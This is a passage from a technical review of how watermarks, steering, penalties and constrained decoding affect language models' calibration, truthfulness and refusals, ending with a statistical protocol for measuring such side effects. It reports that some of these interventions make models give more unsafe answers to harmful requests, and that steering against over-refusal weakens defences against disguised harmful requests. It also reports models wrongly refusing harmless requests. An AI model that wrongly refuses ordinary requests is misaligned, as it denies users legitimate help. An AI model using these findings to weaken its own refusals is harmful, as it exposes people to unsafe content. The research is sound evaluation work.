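| Qwen 3 32B | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

Accuracy fell most on hard problems. Olmo's accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8% with steering from the start. That is six fewer correct answers in 120 attempts, which could be chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that extra confidence early on stops the model from reconsidering important steps.

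The steering also removed hedges. On one AIME problem, Olmo originally proposed 107, then raised the possibility of a smaller answer. With stronger steering from that point, it wrote "So I'll go with 107" and stopped. The answer was correct, so the hedge had been unnecessary. But the steering adds the same push whether an answer is right or wrong, and nothing in these results suggests that hedges disappeared mainly from right answers. Because confidence rose and accuracy did not, the steering probably made the models' wording more assertive without making it more informative.

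In a related experiment, Cheng and colleagues replaced a model's final proposal with a hedged version of the same answer, and the probability that the next word would signal a recheck rose by about 30 percentage points. Some of this increase came from inserting unfamiliar text, since a neutral sentence raised the probability by 9.5 points on Qwen 3 32B. A penalty or ban that removes hedges could therefore also reduce checking, which might affect accuracy.

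### Watermarks, constraints and penalties

Brief literature searches on calibration under watermarks and under constrained decoding found no study that measured calibration error with and without the intervention. The searches did not cover penalties or hedging rates, so relevant measurements may exist.

Research on watermarks offers some indirect evidence. Verma and colleagues use "behavioral calibration" to mean truthfulness and safety rather than the match between confidence and accuracy. They found that watermarks lowered truthfulness even on questions that allow many wordings, while some models became more cautious. Extra caution improves calibration only if models apply it mainly to answers that would have been wrong. In the medical audit by Rieff and colleagues, strong watermarks increased the share of Phi-4's right answers that relied on a confidently stated false premise. This could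 be because the model made more false statements, rather than because it expressed less doubt about them.

*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) warns that constraining an answer to a format can distort the model's probabilities. Reddy and colleagues show this in a single example, where constrained decoding spread the probability over several numbers and gave the wrong answer, "27", a confidence of 0.46. With their method, in which the model first writes an unconstrained draft, the correct answer, "14", got a confidence of almost 1.0. The draft helped with the answer, but one example can't show whether it helped with calibration. A confidence of 0.46 is reasonable for a doubtful answer, and a method that pushes confidence towards 1.0 would harm calibration whenever the draft was wrong.

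The closest evidence on penalties comes from Frustratingly Simple Decoding, another method that Hashimoto and colleagues tested, which subtracts from a token's probability when it would continue a phrase already in the text. On TriviaQA, it cut the prediction-rejection ratio from 63.0 to 33.8 on Llama 2 7B and from 64.9 to 23.4 on Zephyr. The penalty also made Llama 2 7B's answers worse, with quality falling from 11.4 to 5.0. In translation, however, it raised the ratio on Llama 2 13B from 32.9 to 56.5. Contrastive search, which also discourages repetition but keeps the model's original probabilities, caused no comparable drop on TriviaQA.

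## Do the side effects interact with safety training?

The side effects probably do interact with safety training, though not always for the worse. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests makes its answers less sensitive to temperature and sampling cut-offs. It also tends to make the model overconfident, and its refusals often depend on the first few words, where a small change in decoding can change the whole reply. Few studies apply the same intervention to both a base model, which has had only its initial training, and its safety-trained version. That comparison is needed to separate an interaction from damage the intervention would cause without safety training. All the open-weight models tested below have 70 billion parameters or fewer.

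### Two watermarks and ten models

Verma and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) compared green-list and Gumbel-max watermarks with ordinary sampling. They mainly tested Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and their appendices add six more models. All ten are instruction-tuned, and they range from 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The tests used a temperature of 1, which is higher than the 0.7 or so common in practice, and the damage shrank at lower temperatures.

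The models answered three sets of prompts:

- TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, with GPT-4o mini scoring each answer from 0 to 5
- 3,819 harmful prompts, with an AI judge classing each reply as safe or unsafe
- 680 harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How to kill a Python process"

Truthfulness fell for all four main models under both watermarks, and it fell further under the green-list watermark. Among the larger models, Mistral Small 24B lost a good deal, while Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 27B stayed close to their unwatermarked scores. Some of the drop may come from vaguer answers rather than false ones, because an answer that is "true but could be more precise" gets 4 points instead of 5.

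Refusals of harmless requests rose in Phi-3 Mini by 14.2% under the green-list watermark and 43.5% under the Gumbel-max watermark. In Qwen2 7B, they fell by 7.0% and 9.1% respectively, while unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused about as many harmless requests as before but gave more unsafe answers. Larger model size did not reliably prevent this, since Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 27B also gave more unsafe answers under both watermarks.

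The wording doesn't make clear whether these percentages are relative changes or percentage points, and the difference is large for Phi-3 Mini. Without a watermark, the model wrongly refused about 100 of the 680 requests. A relative rise of 43.5% would add about 44 refusals, while a rise of 43.5 percentage points would add nearly 300.

Some of the smaller shifts could be chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful prompts and repeated each one with five random seeds. At a temperature of 1, between 13% and 24% of the prompts got different labels (refused, partly answered or answered) across the five runs. On average, about 6% of replies differed from the most common label for their prompt, so two ordinary runs would disagree on roughly one prompt in ten. If replies to Verma and colleagues' prompts vary as much, chance alone would typically move the count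 of unsafe answers by about 20 out of 3,819, or 0.5 points. Their largest shifts are well beyond that, such as up to 200 more unsafe answers about economic harm under the green list, but chance could explain a change of 0.4%.

### Safety scores and wrongful refusals

A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score. Phi-3 Mini gave fewer unsafe answers under the green list, which looks like an improvement until one sees that it also turned away more harmless requests. An invented example with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests shows the difference:

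| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Handled correctly, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 180 |
| More cautious | 96 | 30 | 166 |
| Better at telling them apart | 96 | 10 | 186 |

A safety test alone would score the last two models equally.

The two scores also help to test explanations. Verma and colleagues suggest that words needed for a refusal may land on the red list more often in some models than in others. But the lists are random with respect to meaning and change with the context, so over many contexts they should not favour either refusing or complying. On average, a green list shrinks the lead of the more likely option, as in the earlier two-token example. If a refusal depended on one such choice, a model would refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. Instead, Phi-3 Mini and Qwen2 7B each became either more cautious or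 less cautious with both kinds of request, as if the watermark had moved a threshold for refusing.

### Refusals settled by the opening words

A threshold could move in this way if one early choice decides the whole reply, and there is good evidence that refusals often work like that. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), all 300 recorded refusals from Qwen2.5-Omni opened with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the first sentence of a small reasoning model's reasoning largely determined whether it refused a borderline prompt, and that first sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes.

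Admissions of ignorance can depend on a stock phrase too. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to predict when Qwen3-1.7B would decline a question it couldn't answer, then checked which words the probe's direction favoured. The top ten were all forms of "as", because the model nearly always declined with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The probe had detected the upcoming phrase rather than a general signal of what the model knows. A penalty or ban that made this phrase less likely might therefore reduce abstention in such a model, even if its knowledge and uncertainty stayed the same.

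Shared opening words also make refusals vulnerable to the fixed-key effect described earlier, in which every reply gets the same random numbers at its first token. Suppose the choice is between a refusing opener with probability p and an answering opener with probability 1 − p. Under Gumbel-max, the model refuses when

p > a / (a + b), where a = −ln r(refusing opener) and b = −ln r(answering opener)

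If the key gives the refusing opener 0.3 and the answering one 0.8, the model answers every request that it would otherwise have refused less than 84% of the time. Swapping the two numbers lowers this cut-off to 16%, and the model refuses every request that it would have refused more often than that. Averaged over all keys, the refusal rate is exactly p, as the guarantee requires.

This could explain why a watermark that preserves probabilities on average made one model more cautious and another less cautious. It is still a conjecture, because it depends on how the software seeds the first token and none of the studies discussed here compares refusal rates across keys.

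Ordinary random sampling weakens refusals less. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, raised the temperature to 2, far above normal use, on seven safety-trained models with up to 27 billion parameters. On prompts they had refused under greedy decoding, the models still refused 91.9% of the time on average, with a range of 84% to 98%.

Howard and colleagues also use the predictable openings as a safeguard. Their method starts each reply with greedy decoding and compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the decoder discards it and samples normally from the original prompt. Otherwise, the user gets the greedy refusal. This kept 98.3% of refusals and left at least 98.1% of the other prompts on ordinary sampling. The method doesn't distinguish justified refusals from wrongful ones, so it preserves both.

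### Choosing among several replies

Verma and colleagues propose a different remedy. The watermarked model writes two to four replies, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A reward model is a separate model trained to predict which replies people prefer. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the change relative to a single unmarked reply is at least

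0.68 × σ × √(ln n) − ε

where n is the number of replies, σ is the standard deviation of their scores and ε is the average loss from the watermark. Two replies guarantee a gain of 0.56σ before the loss is subtracted. Because the square root of a logarithm grows so slowly, doubling that guaranteed gain takes 16 replies and tripling it takes 512. The true expected gain is somewhat larger (about 1.03σ with four replies, against a guaranteed 0.80σ), but it flattens out in the same way.

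With four replies, truthfulness matched or exceeded the unmarked score on all four main models and came close to full recovery on the three largest. Unsafe answers and wrongful refusals also generally fell. In tests with two replies, the watermark remained about as easy to detect. Picking the reply with the lowest perplexity instead did not reliably help, which fits the earlier evidence that fluency is a poor guide to errors.

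However, the comparison favours the remedy, because it sets the best of several watermarked replies against a single unwatermarked one. Choosing the best of four replies would presumably improve an unwatermarked model too. A fair test would give both models the same number of attempts. Without that test, a developer can tell that the watermarked system has caught up, but not whether the watermark still does harm.

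In one experiment, the same reward model chose the replies and measured the recovery, so some improvement was guaranteed. The truthfulness and safety results are more convincing because other models judged them, and a second reward model gave similar results. But all these judges may have similar biases. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work in which reward models often gave confident replies higher scores whether or not they were right. Selecting replies by reward could therefore remove useful hedges, but Verma and colleagues did not measure calibration.

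Gumbel-max normally produces the same reply every time, so it needs a further change before the remedy can work. Verma and colleagues use the watermarked scores as probabilities and sample from them instead of always taking the top token. This gives up the guarantee that tokens are chosen, on average, at the model's original probabilities. A token with a probability of 90% now comes out 82% of the time on average, about as often as it would at a temperature of 1.5 with only one other possible token.

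### What a base model adds to the comparison

Without base models, Verma and colleagues can't show that watermarks damage safety training in particular, rather than damaging models in general. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, made the necessary comparison for temperature and top-p sampling. They gave base and instruction-tuned Llama models science and mathematics questions from MMLU, first at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.9, then at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off:

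| Model | Accuracy, cautious settings | Accuracy, random settings | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 12.5 |

The interaction is the base model's loss minus the tuned model's loss. It is 11.9 points for the larger pair and 4.5 for the smaller. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 2 to 5 points, so the smaller difference could easily be chance. The base model lost more in both pairs, which is consistent with *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024), which found tuned models less dependent on the decoding method across several model families.

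Yang and colleagues explain the result with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, calculated as the exponential of the average entropy per token. Tuning cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a reply it could fall from 12 to 1.2. With so few plausible tokens left, changing the temperature has little effect on which one is chosen.

That protection may not extend to watermarks. Predictable text carries a weaker watermark signal, so a developer has to strengthen the watermark to keep a tuned model's text equally detectable, and this could cancel the protection.

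*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base version to how a question was phrased, so tuning does not make a model steadier in every respect. This matters for any intervention that changes early words. A tuned model might resist the initial change better but react more strongly to the later drift in wording, though none of these studies tested that.

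These comparisons also cover all training after pretraining, not just refusal training. The stage that causes most of the narrowing differs between models. In the OLMo 2 family, training on example answers reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter model by 42%, while the later preference training reduced it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, preference training had the larger effect, at 26% against 15%.

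### A calibration problem that comes before the intervention

Post-training changes the starting point for calibration as well. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised expected calibration error by 0.131. Adding the chat template raised the error by another 0.027. Four of the six pairs show the pattern:

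| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The gap was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence.

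An intervention can therefore have opposite effects on the calibration of base and tuned models. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the decoder always picks the likelier one. A base model gives its leading answer a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time, while a tuned model gives 95% and is right 75% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 leaves every answer unchanged but lowers their confidence to 60% and 81%. The base model, which was perfectly calibrated, is now underconfident by 10 points, while the tuned model's overconfidence shrinks from 20 points to 6. An experimenter who tested only the tuned model might conclude that the intervention improves calibration in general, when it has only offset that model's existing overconfidence.

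Agreement between samples has a similar problem. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence. By this measure, base models with up to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly, but instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated. They argue that pretraining penalises miscalibration. If a model were 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would improve its predictions of the training text, so pretraining should already have lowered it. Later training rewards preferred answers instead, so this penalty no longer applies.

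Tuning can leave little disagreement among a model's sampled answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers per question from Qwen3-14B. All ten fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned one. When all ten agree, agreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and in the main experiment on TruthfulQA, token entropy did only slightly better than guessing on such questions. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 in that experiment reduced the share of questions with a single group from 62% to 38%, but didn't solve the problem. The effect also varies widely between models. The rate was 5.5% for a tuned Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for a tuned Mistral 7B, so the training recipe matters as much as whether a model has been tuned.

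### Steering away from wrongful refusals

Steering can change a model's refusals by accident, as ITI did on Llama 3 8B, or on purpose. Goyal and Daumé III studied steering meant to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. They tested five methods on four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and checked whether the models still refused when they should.

On ordinary inputs, the steering mostly worked as intended. Compliance with harmless requests from the main test set rose by 4 to 32 points. Safety on plainly harmful requests changed by between −10 and +5 points, and most of these changes were not significant. General knowledge and mathematics scores also held up, except under one method on Qwen2.5 7B.

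Every steering method weakened every model's defences against harmful requests disguised to look acceptable, even though the examples used to develop the steering directions included justified refusals to preserve. One method also removes from the steering direction whatever it shares with the direction for justified refusals. This method kept safety on undisguised requests within 3 points of the original or improved it, but it still weakened defences against disguised ones.

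Goyal and Daumé III trace the problem to the models' activations. In Qwen2.5 7B, activations for disguised harmful requests were much closer to those for harmless requests than activations for plain harmful requests were. An intervention that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore affects its response to disguised harmful ones too. The methods that reduced wrongful refusals most also tended to weaken defences against disguised requests most.

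## How to measure a side effect

Several disputes in this field persist because nobody ran the comparison that would settle them. The protocol below includes the comparisons that are most often missing:

1. Fix the model version, prompts, temperature, cut-offs, penalties and length limit, and save every answer under its question's number.
2. Run the unaltered model twice with different random seeds.
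3. Run the intervention's own code at a setting that should change nothing.
4. Tune competing interventions on separate prompts until each does its job equally well.
5. Test several strengths, and several watermark keys or steering directions.
6. Score each answer as right, wrong, declined or unfinished, without telling the grader which run it came from.
7. Count the answers that changed in each direction, and calculate a margin of error.
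8. Measure calibration separately, on the questions that both runs answered.

Anyone can run all of these tests on an open-weight model. On a commercial chatbot, outsiders can test the effect of a required format, but they usually can't turn off the watermark or access the activations, so only the company can run the other tests.

### The unaltered model against itself

Two runs of the same model, with no intervention in either, can differ enough to look like a side effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran Qwen2.5 7B twice on the same 40 hard mathematics and programming problems at a temperature of 0.7. The outcome changed on nine of them, and the number of mathematics problems solved fell from 19 to 15 out of 27. An evaluator who had turned on a watermark between the runs would probably have attributed the drop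 to it.

Totals can stay similar even when individual answers change. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in one run and 8 in a retest, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully remove the noise between runs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, repeated a test of about 25,000 questions on Llama 3.1 8B. Running the same command again changed 1.3% of the scores, and changing the hardware or software changed up to 2.8%, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. The runs with and without the intervention should therefore use the same machine and software. Lowering the temperature just to reduce noise is a mistake, because it changes the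 behaviour under test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1. The model's expected score is 67% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at zero.

The share of answers that change doesn't show how much harm an intervention did. Kübler and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that store numbers less precisely. One changed 8.7% of the scores without losing accuracy, while the other changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. The seed-against-seed run shows how much change to expect by chance. Comparing the number of answers that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right shows whether the model got worse.

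### Settings that should do nothing, and one that should do harm

Step 3 is to check the software for bugs. A green-list bias of 0, a steering strength of 0 or a repetition penalty of 1 should leave accuracy the same, apart from chance. Kaplan used this kind of control in a study of methods for speeding up generation and found two bugs that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

A tester can replace the key-derived numbers in Gumbel-max and SynthID with fresh random ones, since these methods have no bias to set to zero. This would also help explain the losses in Ye and colleagues' tests. If the decoder applied the watermark before the sampling cut-off, the version with fresh random numbers should lose as much accuracy as the real one, which would show that the order of steps, not the key, caused the loss.

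A test that finds no side effect may be too weak to detect one, so it also needs to be tried on an intervention with a known side effect. The green-list watermark at 50% detectability, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 2 points, would be a better check than the same watermark at 98%, because almost any test would detect the 22-point drop at that setting.

### Matching interventions by what they achieve

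Comparing two watermarks at their default settings may only show which default is stronger. Testers should match watermarks by detectability on texts of similar length, repetition penalties by how much repetition remains, and steering methods by how far they shift the target behaviour. For constrained decoding, the useful figure is the share of replies a program can read, measured with the same prompt in every run.

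Comparing interventions matched at a single point can still mislead, as it did for SynthID in the medical audit by Rieff and colleagues. Results at several levels would show developers how much the last few points of detection add to the side effect. Tuning and testing need separate prompts, because most of the steering settings that met Raj's strictest accuracy limit failed it on new questions.

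A single watermark key can favour some answers by chance, so the tester calculates the net loss for several keys and includes the spread between them in the margin of error. Similarly, the tester builds steering directions from different sets of prompt pairs to check whether a side effect comes from steering the behaviour itself or from one particular set of examples.

It also helps to state the smallest effect that a test could have detected. Ong and colleagues put theirs at 0.10 to 0.12 points on their four-point scale, so readers know that a null result doesn't rule out smaller effects.

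### Working out a published result

Ye and colleagues' test of the δ-reweighting watermark, mentioned earlier, shows how to do the statistics. Of 1,000 answers, 71 went from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. If b and c are those two counts and N is the number of questions, then

net loss = (b − c) / N

standard error = √[ (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)² ] / √N

The net loss is 36 / 1,000, or 3.6 points. The standard error is √(0.106 − 0.0013) / √1,000, or 1.02 points. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 5.6 points.

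Ye and colleagues report a much narrower interval, 3.1 to 3.9. Their interval for TextSeal in the same table, 1.8 to 5.8, is close to the formula's 1.8 to 6.0. For a third watermark, MorphMark, they report a loss of 12.1 points with an interval of 11.5 to 13.7, while the formula gives 9.4 to 14.8. They don't explain why two of the three intervals are so narrow. The problem may be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

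McNemar's test, published in 1947, asks whether the imbalance could be chance. It ignores the 894 answers that did not change between right and wrong. If the watermark has no effect on accuracy, each of the 106 changed answers is equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 36² / 106 = 12.2

By chance alone, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The exact version of the test uses the probability of getting 71 or more heads in 106 fair coin tosses, which is about 1 in 3,000. The two runs therefore differed by more than luck, but the test can't show whether the watermark's design, software or key caused the loss.

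McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same passage are related, as are rewordings of one question. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error three times as large on one reading test. Treating each group as a single unit when calculating the margin of error corrects for this.

Testing many combinations of model and intervention also raises the risk of false positives. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every comparison made.

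### How many questions a test needs

The number of question pairs needed depends on the loss to be detected, d, and the share of answers that change, p:

pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p − d²) / d²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss if it exists.

| Net loss to detect | 5% of answers change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
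| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,740 |

Most of the tests described in earlier sections used 2,000 questions or fewer, so they could easily have missed a 1-point loss. For a model that gets half its answers right, detecting a loss of that size without pairing, from two separate averages, would take about 39,000 questions per run instead of the 7,800 needed with pairing. Step 1 therefore includes saving each answer under its question's number. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had 5,000 questions per condition but did not link the results across conditions, so it could not use McNemar's test and based its claim of equal performance on three run averages.

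Few factual benchmarks have 7,800 questions, but a tester can ask each question several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. If all of the 10% change comes from such variation, asking each question ten times in each run cuts the number of questions needed to about 780, though the model still writes as many answers. Under Gumbel-max, each repeat needs a new key, because the same key would produce the same answer.

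Dropping questions whose score never changes also reduces the computation needed. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a large multiple-choice test and found that they could remove nearly half the questions while keeping most of the changes caused by lower precision. The drop in score is larger on the remaining questions than on the full test, so it overstates the model's overall drop. A strong watermark might also change answers that stay the same under ordinary sampling.

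Failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. To claim an intervention is harmless, a tester should choose the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 1 point, and show that the whole 90% interval lies within 1 point of zero. If 10% of answers change and the true effect is zero, the tester needs about 8,600 pairs for an 80% chance of showing this.

### Choosing factual questions

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, consider TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, on which many of the studies in earlier sections rely, too easy to separate the leading models. Their own set has 1,000 questions, cut down from the 4,326 in OpenAI's SimpleQA. They corrected or removed questions with wrong answers and thinned out near-duplicates, including most of 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Two larger efforts are also available:

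- *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tell the model to answer only if it is confident, which makes the set useful for studying abstention.
- *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes questions that reflect what many users ask about, with stable answers that Wikipedia supports.

Side effects can be harder to detect on very difficult question sets. In Meta's tests, Qwen 3.5-27B got about 16% of the original SimpleQA questions right, which leaves few right answers for a watermark to spoil. An older, easier set may be more sensitive for models of this size. A pilot run can show which set the unaltered model gets roughly half right.

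The tester should not keep only the questions that the model got right in the pilot. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, its pilot score on the kept questions will be 100%, but it will score about 60% when it answers them again, so it would appear to lose about 40 points even with no intervention.

These sets test recall, so a test of faithfulness to a document needs prompts that include a passage containing the answer. For long answers, Ye and colleagues point to FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and checks whether each has support, and SAFE, which searches for evidence to check the answer. An evaluation should report the number of claims alongside the share that are correct, since a model can raise the share by making fewer claims. Claims from the same answer are also related, so 50 answers with 20 claims each do not count as 1,000 independent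 tests.

### Declined, hedged and unfinished answers

A simple way to count abstentions is to search for stock phrases. One of the three graders in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) is a rule that counts a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains "not sure", "unable to answer" or one of several similar phrases. The rule always gives the same result for the same text, but it would count "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" as an abstention. It would also miss a reply that abstains by explaining that a television show never states the number the question asks for. Haas and colleagues found that model graders have trouble with such soft refusals too.

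Recording the answer and the hedge separately is better because it lets the tester compare how often hedges appear on wrong answers and on right ones. Suppose a model hedges on 24 of 40 wrong answers (60%) and 12 of 60 right ones (20%). If a penalty removes half of the hedges at random, the rates fall to 30% and 10%. Accuracy stays the same, but the gap between the two rates, which helps readers spot wrong answers, shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20.

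Unfinished replies need their own category. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* counts a reasoning model's reply as an abstention if it reaches the length limit before the reasoning ends. This rule could mislead in a watermark test. Rieff and colleagues found that watermarking the hidden reasoning can make replies much longer, and a model stuck in a loop would look more cautious because its unfinished replies would count as abstentions.

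### Why calibration error needs company

Calibration error can improve when confidence has not changed at all. Take a model that answers 50 questions at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then answers 50 at 60% confidence and gets only 20 right. An intervention makes it decline the second group and leaves everything else alone:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 65, 35, 0 | 45, 5, 50 |
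| Accuracy on all questions | 65% | 45% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 65% | 90% |
| SimpleQA score | 65 | 60 |
| Omniscience Index | 30 | 40 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.090 |

The SimpleQA score, which is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, falls. The Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, rises. Both results are valid because the two measures weigh declined questions differently, but reporting only one would hide the trade-off. A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

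On the 50 questions that the model answered both times, calibration error is zero before and after the intervention, so the apparent improvement came from abstention alone. The original model's 50 most confident answers include the same 45 correct ones, so a developer could have got this result with a confidence cut-off. It therefore makes sense to compare accuracy at an equal number of answers.

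A loss of accuracy can also make an intervention look better by lowering calibration error. If a model is right 70% of the time but gives its answers 60% confidence, its calibration error is 0.10. An intervention that makes one in seven of the correct answers wrong, without changing the model's confidence, lowers accuracy to 60% and calibration error to zero.

A report of calibration error should also give the counts of right, wrong and declined answers, the average confidence minus accuracy (with its sign), the Brier score, and a measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. McNemar's test does not work for calibration error, which is calculated over a set of answers rather than for each one. *Maya a1* (2026) instead uses the bootstrap, which redraws the test questions at random 1,000 times and recalculates the error each time. To compare two runs, the tester should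 use the same draws for both.

### Checking the judge

Most of these tests use a language model to grade the answers. This works well for short factual answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers, and most of the disagreements involved partly correct answers or other unclear cases. But the 1.8% disagreement rate is still larger than a 1-point side effect.

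Random grading errors are less of a problem than a judge's bias against one run's style. If a judge mislabels 1% of answers at random, it adds about 20 false changes per 1,000 pairs, roughly equal in both directions, which widens the margin of error without creating a loss. But a judge that is even slightly harsher on one run's style can show a loss where there is none. Grading identical replies to the same question only once, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* does, removes some of the random errors.

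Judges also differ in strictness. On Kaplan's seven-point scale, Claude Opus 5 rated answers 0.36 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 5, though the two ranked the interventions in the same order. The same judge should therefore grade every run in a comparison, and a second judge should regrade a sample. The tester also has to check the judge's agreement with people separately for each kind of error, because agreement varied widely between kinds in the physician's review of Rieff and colleagues' audit.

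Pairing makes it practical for a person to check the judge's work. In a test like Ye and colleagues', the net loss depends only on the 106 of 1,000 pairs in which the judge found a change, and one person could read all of them in a day or two. Reading a random sample of the other 894 would show whether the judge had missed any changes.
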